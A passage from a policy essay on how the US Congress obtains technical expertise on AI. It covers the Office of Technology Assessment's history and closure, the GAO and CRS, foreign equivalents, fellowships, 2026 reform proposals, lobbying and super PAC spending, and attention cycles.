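Leaving out recommendations doesn't make a report neutral. Richard Sclove, in a study for the Wilson Center, argued that OTA's work sometimes gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because analysts make value judgements when they decide what to study and which effects to count. Analysts in any such office make similar judgements, for example if they count deaths and financial losses from AI but not lost privacy. But a reader who can see all the options and the reasoning behind them is more likely to notice what is missing.

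OTA produced about 750 reports and other papers, releasing about 50 a year at its height (Behrens, 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*). Its budget at the end was about $22 million a year, which divided by 50 publications comes to roughly $440,000 each. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to around 200. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on its board, said in 1995 that 58% of OTA's staff had PhDs, compared with 4% at the GAO (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*).

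According to the Brennan Center, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution during the debates over the Clean Air Act and helped committees in both chambers model the effects of different provisions. Supporters also credit an OTA study of the Social Security Administration's computers with saving more than $350 million, enough to fund the office for about 16 years at its final budget. The savings figure comes from a letter asking Congress to fund the office again, and nobody can know what the Social Security Administration would have bought without the study.

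The office was not trusted at first and took most of a decade to build a good reputation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), based partly on OTA's archives, describes the office's troubled first years. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. Board members also had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in the selection of advisory panels. From 1979 a new director, John Gibbons, worked to keep the office out of party fights.

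### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee for that budget, acknowledged that OTA had solid professionals and had done a good job. But he said it duplicated the work of other agencies, since the CRS and the GAO both had people who worked on science.

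OTA's defenders replied that the agencies did different jobs. Senator Daniel Inouye said that the GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the CRS was busy answering members' requests. The House adopted an amendment to transfer OTA's functions to the CRS, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that merging two such different bodies would substantially harm the CRS. Congress closed OTA without transferring its functions.

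The most common complaint about OTA, from supporters and critics, was that it was slow. Its panels and reviews meant that studies could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had already decided. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, said that late reports might have intellectual value but did not help Congress do its job. OTA's supporters pointed out that it also gave testimony, briefings and informal advice while a study was under way. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. Both sides could be right, since a report can remain useful for years even if it came too late for a vote. The problem would be worse for AI, since only seven weeks separated the June draft of the Great American AI Act from the July bill that replaced its computing threshold.

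In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded OTA, passed on colleagues' accusations that its studies were mediocre and mostly sat unused in a warehouse. Five years later, however, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged OTA's quality checks to be about as careful as those of the other support agencies.

Heritage was much more critical of OTA on bias. In 1984 OTA published a paper casting doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it. Gibbons asked three experts to review the paper and followed their advice to stand by it. Heritage objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Senator Jesse Helms later said OTA was obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. Holt replied that OTA had doubted the plan because the technology would not work as its backers claimed.

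An office that assesses expensive technology honestly will eventually offend somebody powerful, and a split board gives it only some protection. It also hurt OTA that Democrats had controlled the House for its entire existence, because House Republicans had little experience of getting what they wanted from it.

The Federation of American Scientists instead argues that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. Only committee chairs and the board could request a study, so an ordinary member lost little when the office closed. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, wrote at the time that it was small and got lost in the rush to downsize. These accounts are compatible, since the charge of bias gave some Republicans a reason to want the office gone, and few other members used it enough to fight for it. The Federation also campaigns for a new office, which gives it a reason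 to favor its own explanation. A better design could fix a lack of demand, but would do less about a party that dislikes the findings.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act that created it. Congress could therefore reopen the office by appropriating funds and appointing a new board and council.

### The GAO and the Congressional Research Service

The GAO now does most of OTA's old work. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team had grown to 157 by August 2023, according to the Brennan Center, and Transformer put it at more than 100 in June 2026. The team may have shrunk since 2023, as the whole agency is getting smaller. GAO's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would pay for 3,210 staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024.

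The team works faster than OTA did. It writes full assessments, of which the GAO published close to 40 between 2019 and September 2025, and two-page explainers for busy staff, including one on AI agents. Its scientists also take questions directly. Dodaro (2025), then head of the GAO, told senators that these scientists had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in a year. That is about one for every six members, so most offices probably didn't request one.

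Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who used to work at the CRS, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. The House Appropriations Committee said in 2019 that the GAO's structure and culture limited how far it could copy OTA. Auditors are trained to ask whether a programme did what it was supposed to do, but a committee writing an AI bill needs to know what a technology might do in three years. An auditor who speculates about this in print takes a professional risk. The GAO's chief scientist disagrees, and told Duffany that the agency can meet almost any congressional need in science and technology.

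The team also shares a budget with the GAO, which investigates the White House. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to the GAO. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment* (Duffany, 2025) reports that the committee's chair, Tom Cole, wanted to curtail the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". The GAO had been examining whether the administration was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved. Dodaro warned that such a cut would force the agency to stop all technical assistance, which includes reviewing draft bills and preparing questions for witnesses. ArcaMax later reported that the attempt failed, but Congress could have lost most of its technology advice because of a spending dispute unrelated to technology.

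The CRS is often the first place a staffer turns. It had 543 employees in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, to cover everything from farm subsidies to nuclear weapons. It lost more than 27% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and it no longer lends experts to committees. Mark Takano and Sean Casten, two members who want the OTA back, said that "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." Their slogan is unfair to the GAO, which now also publishes reports on emerging trends. But nobody at the CRS has the job of spending a year with outside experts on a question that no member has asked yet.

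### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's parliament has had a technology assessment office, known as TAB, since 1990. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs it under contract, so its analysts are institute researchers, not parliamentary employees. A parliamentary committee decides what they study, and members from each party group follow the work. Transformer notes that Germany was one of the first countries to release a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT came out.

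That is much faster than an 18-month OTA report, though an early overview of a new technology takes less work than a full assessment. TAB could probably move quickly because it already existed. A legislature that has to recruit analysts, agree on a board and find offices after a technology arrives will lose most of the first year. The arrangement with Karlsruhe may also protect the office somewhat, since a parliament that wanted to close it would have to end a contract with a respected research institute, and the researchers would keep their jobs.

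The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is less ambitious. It serves both Houses, and MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. It is best known for its four-page notes, each on a single subject, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students write many of the notes during placements of about three months.

A four-page briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) suits a backbencher who only has to question a minister about a computing threshold, though it won't teach anyone how to set one. Most of the British government's expertise in frontier AI is in the AI Security Institute, which is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits and answers to ministers. An MP who wants to know whether the Institute's tests are any good can't rely on the Institute to judge them, and POST would be a natural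 place to ask.

### Fellowships

A fellowship places a trained specialist in a legislative office for a fixed term, and an outside organisation usually pays for it. The AAAS, a scientific society, runs the oldest large programme in Congress and has sent scientists there since the 1970s. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places emerging-technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Some critics object to the programmes' links with the tech industry.

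Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in 2023 and 2024. She was one of six people in a special group that AAAS assembled as interest in AI grew rapidly. According to *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026), she interviewed on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later, and flew to Washington on 30 August. Congress could hardly have created and filled a permanent post that quickly.

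Wagstaff analysed AI bills for Senator Kelly and also worked on NASA, commercial space and aviation. She met constituents, companies and agencies, and taught the office's staff about using AI. The most interesting part of the job was starting new legislation. She drew up a list of ideas, Kelly chose the ones he wanted, and she developed those with colleagues and looked for partners in the other party.

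One idea became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced in July 2024. It would require the Commerce Department to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign in several languages on what AI can and can't do, where people encounter it in daily life, and how to avoid deception. House members introduced a matching bill that September. Neither passed, and in May 2025 the senators reintroduced theirs, combined with another bill on AI education.

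This is one fellow's account, and a bill about public education provokes much less opposition than one that regulates companies. But it shows that an outsider can get from a list of ideas to a bipartisan bill in under a year. Demand for such experts also exceeds supply. Wagstaff counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so roughly 54 openings for a free expert didn't get an AAAS fellow.

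### When a fellow leaves

A fellow's work can continue after the fellow leaves, as it did when Wagstaff's bill was revived after her post had ended. The bill already had a finished text, two senators who wanted it, and staff who could carry it on. Work that hasn't reached that stage is much easier to lose.

When a fellow leaves, the office mostly loses knowledge that nobody writes into a bill. A fellow who spends six months on an incident-reporting clause knows why it exempts deception in designed tests, which companies objected and whether their objections were sound, and what wording the sponsors tried and gave up. The next adviser sees only the clause, and may see no harm in a proposal to "simplify" the text by deleting the exemption.

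When a fellow leaves, the office also loses the relationships the fellow built. Over time, a fellow learns which staffer in another office reads the text carefully and which academic will return a call on a Sunday. A successor can inherit the phone numbers, but those people have no particular reason to trust someone they don't know.

A one-year fellow is also unlikely to see a difficult bill all the way through, since a Congress lasts two years and bills that haven't passed by then die. Oversight takes even longer. Many of the FRONTIER Act's rules would come months after the law, so a fellow who worked on the text in July 2026 would probably leave before anyone could check whether the rules did what the sponsors wanted.

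Some turnover is useful, because a researcher who left a laboratory last month knows more about current models than one who left five years ago, and because former fellows take an understanding of Congress back to their universities. Offices could keep more of the benefit fairly cheaply by having successive fellows overlap for a month, pairing each fellow with a permanent staffer, and keeping a short record of the options they rejected and why. These measures would not replace a permanent job. Kosar thinks fellowships are good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire.

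### The 2026 proposals

Members and outside groups proposed several ways to rebuild this capacity in 2026. On 29 October, Takano, Casten, Don Beyer, Bill Foster and Jay Obernolte introduced the newest proposal, H.R. 10946, which would revive OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology. Casten, who has a master's degree in biochemical engineering, says in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that he can evaluate energy technologies but doesn't have the same expertise in cybersecurity.

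The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO and the CRS to avoid the old criticism that it duplicated work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. According to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, the bill specified no funding, and Congress had about two months left to pass it.

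Takano's earlier versions of the bill attracted fewer co-sponsors each time: 51 in the Congress that began in 2019, then 31, then 11. Only one of the first 51 was Republican. R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* notes that conservatives in particular doubt whether the OTA model worked and whether it suits Congress now. So it matters that Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, helped lead this attempt.

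The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) still exists in law, so Congress could also fund it instead of passing the new bill. The House approved $6 million for OTA in 2019, but the final spending act left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026, but OTA remains closed.

Two more drafts come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology and security. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write the GAO's technology team into law for ten years. At present the GAO's leaders could eliminate the team in a reorganisation. The draft would give the team's staff "complete research independence", let any member or committee ask for help, list the team's budget separately, and allow fellowships of up to two years. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for sponsors in both chambers.

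The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), also a draft, would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose the adviser from three CRS employees and three members of the GAO team, for a renewable five-year term. The adviser's office would teach members of Congress, lend staff to committees, help committees recruit specialists and keep a database of fellows. It would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, though the draft doesn't require it to invite anyone who disagrees with them.

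Both drafts contain small mistakes that a committee's lawyers would need to catch. Tech FUTURES ties its funding to a date in the wrong subsection. Tech CONNECT gives the two leaders 90 days to carry out paragraph 2, which covers removing the adviser, but the deadline was evidently meant for appointing the adviser.

The POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that helps legislatures use technology, has a more modest proposal. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators in March for $1 million to start a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH) with six staff, which would train House offices to use approved AI tools. C-TECH wouldn't assess technology or advise on AI safety, so it doesn't really compete with the other proposals, although members could easily confuse them.

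| Proposal | Yearly cost | Speed | Independence | Who may ask | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology | Not specified | Two weeks for questions | New office, separate from the GAO and CRS | Any member, in the 2019 version | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Reopening OTA under the 1972 act | $6 million in the last request | Some past studies took 18 months or more | Board with equal numbers from each party | Committee chairs, the board, the director | No funding |
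| Tech FUTURES Act | $13.4 million | "Timely", with no deadline | Research independence inside the GAO | Any member or committee | Draft seeking sponsors in July 2026 |
| Tech CONNECT Act | No sum named | Monthly briefings, no deadline for answers | Either chamber can remove the adviser | Any member or committee | Published draft |
| C-TECH | $1 million | Training and office hours | Independent, House only | House members and staff | Request to appropriators in March 2026 |

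The sums are small for Congress and may be too small for the work. The GAO plans to spend $910 million on 3,210 staff in fiscal 2027, about $283,000 per person. At that rate, $6 million pays for 21 people. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a real equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

The $13.4 million in the Tech FUTURES bill would pay for about 47 people, less than half of the GAO's current team. The GAO could add money from its general budget, as it does now, but future appropriators might treat the figure in the law as the right budget for the team. The commission's summary says the bill would "appropriate" the money, but the text only authorises it, so Congress would still have to provide the funds every year.

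Letting any member ask the office questions would help with the weakness that the Federation of American Scientists sees in OTA, but it would also create a queue. AIP's FYI's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* lists this right among the provisions of the 2019 bill. If each of the 535 members asked one question a year, an office of 21 people would have to answer about 25 per person, or one every two weeks. With a two-week deadline for each answer, staff would have no time for other work. Answering a question about AI audits quickly and well requires someone who has already spent months studying them, so the office would need to exempt some staff from answering members' questions.

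The old board still looks like the best design for independence, since neither party could control it alone. The Tech CONNECT adviser would be in the weakest position, because one chamber could remove the adviser by a simple resolution after an unwelcome briefing. Tech FUTURES protects the team's research from the head of the GAO, but not its budget from the GAO's opponents. A separate office would avoid the GAO's disputes but, as OTA found, would have no larger agency to protect it in disputes it started itself.

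Strengthening the GAO's team is probably the quickest option for the next AI bill, because its staff are already in place and a new office might need years to earn both parties' trust. Congress could do much of this through its ordinary spending bills, without passing either of the commission's drafts. If H.R. 10946 hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

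## Companies and campaign groups as teachers

Until Congress has more experts of its own, companies and campaign groups will do much of the teaching. According to Transformer, company-sponsored briefings fill gaps in Congress's technical knowledge. A frontier developer has the only full records of how its models behaved in training and which tests they failed, and most of the engineers who understand those records work for the company and own shares in it.

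A company can mislead legislators without telling them anything false. Samuel Hammond told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts and a clear commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. An Nvidia engineer could accurately explain why smugglers would get around a proposed export limit without explaining how to write a better one. A legislator who hears only this may conclude that export limits don't work. Kevin Kosar wants Congress to have a neutral broker who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told".

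Campaigners have a stake too, though most won't get richer if a bill passes. Their jobs depend on donors who already think AI is dangerous, and few people take such a job unless they agree. They probably know the evidence for their own side much better than the evidence against it.

### Lobbying as an information subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists usually neither buy votes nor change minds. They spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to persuade. The sums also look too small for bribery. One estimate cited in the paper is that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by giving an extra $180. And legislators often invite think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to offer.

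In Hall and Deardorff's explanation, legislators don't have time to do all the work of influencing bills on every subject they care about. A lobbyist specialises in one subject and offers an information subsidy in the form of free analysis, draft amendments, material for speeches and intelligence about how colleagues will vote. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but acting on one of them takes less work.

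How much a lobbyist shifts an office's effort depends on the kind of help they give. Suppose an office has 40 hours a week for policy work and spends 10 of them on AI. A lobbyist then writes an AI speech that would have taken a staffer 8 hours. If the office splits the 8 hours it saves in the same proportions as before, AI gets 2 more hours and everything else gets 6. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a simple grant, and it mostly benefits subjects the lobbyist doesn't care about.

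They think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to put in its own time to use the help. A lobbyist with a good idea for an amendment still needs a staffer to settle the details and find co-sponsors. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends, the office might raise its own AI time from 10 hours to 16. AI then gets 32 hours of work, while the time for everything else falls from 30 hours to 24. Other subjects don't always lose time, since the office could instead use the help to spend less of its own time on AI. But an office can easily neglect a hospital bill even though nobody argued against it.

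In Hall and Deardorff's account, lobbyists have little reason to deceive the legislators they help, because both want the same result and a reputation for lying can ruin a lobbyist. The harm comes from inequality, because groups that can afford expensive lobbying get more of their allies' time. They write, "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised." A member who insists that lobbyists only provide information may be sincere.

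The paper develops a theory to fit known patterns but does not test it. The results of the experiments in state legislatures fit the theory fairly well. Zelizer's briefings mostly influenced members who already tended to support the sponsor's bills, and the lobbyists Camp and colleagues studied had no detectable effect on legislators' positions.

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. Many legislators still have weak preferences about frontier AI, but few AI bills in Congress have come near a close vote. So companies lobbying Congress are probably mostly helping allies, and they may turn to persuasion if a bill like the FRONTIER Act reaches the floor. ControlAI's cold emails to uncommitted parliamentarians don't fit the theory well, perhaps because a small group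 with a new cause had no allies to help.

### What companies spend on lobbying

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying every quarter. Issue One, a political reform group, compiled the reports for 2025 in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and for the first half of 2026 in *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026).

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
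|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | about $3 million | $1.97 million |

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is the $6 million that Transformer reports for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, minus OpenAI's spending. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was still the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

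These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, and Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million, though the figure depends on what counts as AI lobbying. Watchdogs also add up the reports differently. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. Both groups show growth, but their figures can't safely be compared with each other.

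The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Issue One describes this as about one for every 1.5 members of Congress, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) repeats that ratio, but with 535 members it is one for every 1.65. These lobbyists outnumbered the roughly 56 full-time advocates Mass_Driver counted in all of US AI governance by nearly six to one, though the lobbyists also work on tax, trade and many other issues.

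### AI money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million in the 2026 elections, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit linked to Public First (Axios, 2026, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps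 $31M ready for the midterms*). The table combines Stan's figures with those of White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | For lighter regulation | For stronger safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
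| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

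These are some of the contested races, and the networks did much better elsewhere. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs won every race their candidate was certain to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Crypto companies account for much of that result, having spent more than $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. But Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such spending can do little to change who sits in Congress, so it makes more sense as a way to gain access. Hall and Deardorff suspect that campaign contributions buy access, mainly to legislators who already agree with the donor.

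The results are weak evidence of what voters think of frontier AI laws. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, but Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety. Voters were also angry about data centres, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this opposition helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. A Republican with an AI super PAC's support could therefore have lost for several reasons. Groups that favour safeguards have a slightly better record in the table, but the table is too short to show that their message worked.

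Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending could still affect legislators who are never targeted by it. A legislator thinking of sponsoring the next RAISE Act now knows that it may attract $8 million in opposition, and perhaps $15 million in support. Either prospect gives an ambitious state legislator a reason to have an opinion on AI before learning much about it.

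### Campaign groups and their funders

In the year's most expensive election race over AI, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. POGO also notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Yet Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

Legislators should ask safety advocates the same questions about money that they ask companies. Brad Carson, who criticised the June draft of the Great American AI Act on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also leads Public First's Democratic super PAC, according to Citation Needed. His objection to overriding state laws may be right, but a staffer who hears it should know that he also works with a campaign network partly funded by a leading AI developer.

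Fellowships raise a harder problem, because the fellow works inside the office. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the organisation that runs the Horizon Fellowship. Open Philanthropy's main funder was the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that suited the leading developers. Industry funding drew suspicion too. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund the AAAS's special group of AI fellows, which included Kiri Wagstaff.

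Open Philanthropy replied that it played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon says it is nonpartisan and takes no positions on policy. Fellowship programmes can also point out that the host office chooses the fellow and directs the work, as Senator Kelly's office did with Wagstaff.

These replies are a good answer to the charge that donors dictate advice, but a weaker one to the charge that donors set the agenda. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a free specialist for a year is a very large subsidy. An office with a free AI expert will do more about AI, just as it would have done more about rural hospitals with a free expert on those. A programme can also favour one view without anyone's instruction if people who worry about extinction are more likely to apply. Offices could reduce this problem by asking for a list of donors before they interview anyone and by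 having a permanent staffer check the fellow's drafts.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it. One way this can happen is through compliance costs that only big companies can afford, and David Sacks made this charge against Dario Amodei's plan.

The best way to judge whether a rule would keep startups out is to look at who would have to comply. A clause that binds Anthropic and exempts startups can't do much to keep them out. The revenue threshold in the June draft would have spared a small firm with a custom model. The charge of shutting out startups is stronger against a licence that every developer needs, or a technical standard that copies one company's existing methods. Lighter rules can serve commercial interests too. A single national rulebook would save large developers the cost of following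 many state laws, which gives their investors a good reason to fund a campaign for one.

A company's motive and the merits of its proposal are separate questions. In 2012 the US government shut down some cheap bus lines that ran between Chinatowns in different cities. Jim Epstein of Reason, a libertarian magazine, blamed pressure from Greyhound and other large operators and argued that officials had largely fabricated the charges. Federal investigators had reported a fatal accident rate seven times that of conventional lines. Greyhound could have wanted its competitors gone even if their buses were dangerous. Amodei's company could likewise gain from a rule that the public also needs.

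Bill drafters can make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would have required the regulator to publish every exemption it granted, given citizens a right to protest its decisions and receive a prompt answer, and created a deputy administrator to investigate misconduct inside the agency. These provisions help only if someone outside the industry reads the exemptions and has time to object.

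### Safeguards and their gaps

Disclosure of funding is the cheapest safeguard. It works best when a company pays a lobbyist directly, and badly when the money passes through intermediaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced more than $30 million that Leading the Future had routed through new Delaware companies, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. On the other side, Public First's linked nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, although Anthropic's gift is public. Lobbying reports list the bills that lobbyists worked on, but not what they told a staffer or which sentences they drafted. No form records sincere beliefs or a staffer's hope of a job at an AI company.

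**Opposing experts in one session** can supply the arguments that each side leaves out. Legislators seldom hear both sides unless someone arranges it because, in Hall and Deardorff's account, each side lobbies its own allies. The method fails when the opponents share an interest. For example, two developers may argue about a computing threshold while both hoping that nobody brings up liability. Inviting one speaker from each side can also make a lopsided question look balanced. The side with more staff may still have an advantage after the session, because it can offer to write the amendment.

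**Publicly paid advisers** don't represent a client, and they can help legislators with subjects that no one lobbies on. But they rarely have access to an AI developer's internal records, so they may depend on the developer for the facts they are supposed to check. They may also avoid conclusions that would anger whoever sets their budget.

**Published materials** let opponents correct a briefing. If every group that briefed a legislature put its slides and proposed bill text online, a rival could find misleading charts, and a reporter could compare a company's draft with the clause a member later introduced. This would also expose groups that tell each party a different story. García Martínez warns ControlAI's fellow advocates against doing that, because legislators who notice will stop trusting them. Publication misses what people say aloud, which may include the most persuasive part, and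 some materials, such as a detailed briefing on biological weapons, shouldn't go online.

**Separating explanation from a request for support** gives legislators time to check what they have heard before they commit themselves. ControlAI combines the two, and treats a legislator's signature as a sign that they understand the issue. But a request also shows legislators what the group wants, while a group that asks for nothing can still slant its examples and return a month later seeking support for a bill. It is probably best for a group to state its eventual request at the start but not accept an answer until a second meeting.

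Even with these safeguards, a subsidy could still change what an office works on. A lobbyist can disclose every donor, publish every slide and debate every opponent, and still get 16 hours of a staffer's week by being helpful. To limit this, a member could decide at the start of a session which AI questions matter most to constituents and roughly how many staff hours each deserves, then check a few months later where the hours went. If most went to the clause with the most helpful lobbyist, the member can move a staffer to something else.

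## Keeping legislators engaged after the headlines fade

A member who gives AI ten staff hours a week in January may have moved on by June, and may lose an election before the law takes effect. Politicians' collective interest in AI safety has also shifted, surging in 2023, fading in 2025 and coming back in 2026.

### Why attention lapses

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a pattern in American environmental politics that he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

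1. Experts know about a problem, but the public hasn't noticed it.
2. Alarming events make the public notice, and people feel sure that somebody can fix it quickly.
3. People find out what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Some people get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem takes over.
5. Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes from the second stage usually survive.

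Downs expected public attention to fade from problems that hurt only a minority at any one time, that come from arrangements many people benefit from, and that stop being exciting. Frontier AI fits the first two conditions well but the third less well, because developers keep releasing more capable models. Attention to AI may therefore rise and fall several times.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a different account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A legislature can attend to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the industry concerned. Policy then barely changes for years. Eventually an event, or a new way of describing the problem, draws in outsiders. Other committees claim the subject, and policy changes a lot in a short time. A new group of specialists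 then takes over, sometimes for decades. If this is right, lapses of attention are normal, and policy depends greatly on who is left in charge of the subject during them.

Elections also interrupt legislators' engagement. A new majority in Congress replaces every committee chair, and the turnover at Britain's 2024 election presumably removed many MPs who had started to learn about AI. Congress also faces less deadline pressure on AI bills than on spending bills. Parts of the government shut down if it doesn't pass its spending bills, but nothing visible happens when it leaves an AI bill in committee for another year.

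### The surge of 2023 and the retreat of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about six months, its chief executive had testified to Congress and warned of human extinction. In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings where senators heard from executives, researchers and campaigners. The forums led to the Senate group's 2024 report. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

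By 2025, governments had become less interested in AI safety. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the word "safety" did not appear in that summer's AI statement from the G7, a group of rich democracies. Two years earlier, the G7 had written a code of conduct for AI developers that focused heavily on risk. The summit series that began at Bletchley moved to Paris, where governments mostly discussed investment. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress, which had explored its own AI laws in 2023 and 2024, considered blocking state AI laws.

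Kraus mainly blames the Trump administration's influence, but also competition with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Trump's return can't explain France's reversal, though. France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then opposed regulating them about 18 months later, in 2023. In between, the French startup Mistral raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that compliance costs could put it out of business. This is close to Downs's third stage.

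Congress kept hearing from many witnesses about AI, but politicians lost interest in its dangers. Anyone who measured engagement by counting hearings would have missed that change. The testing institutes also survived, with new names and somewhat different jobs, as Downs would have predicted.

### The alarm of September 2026

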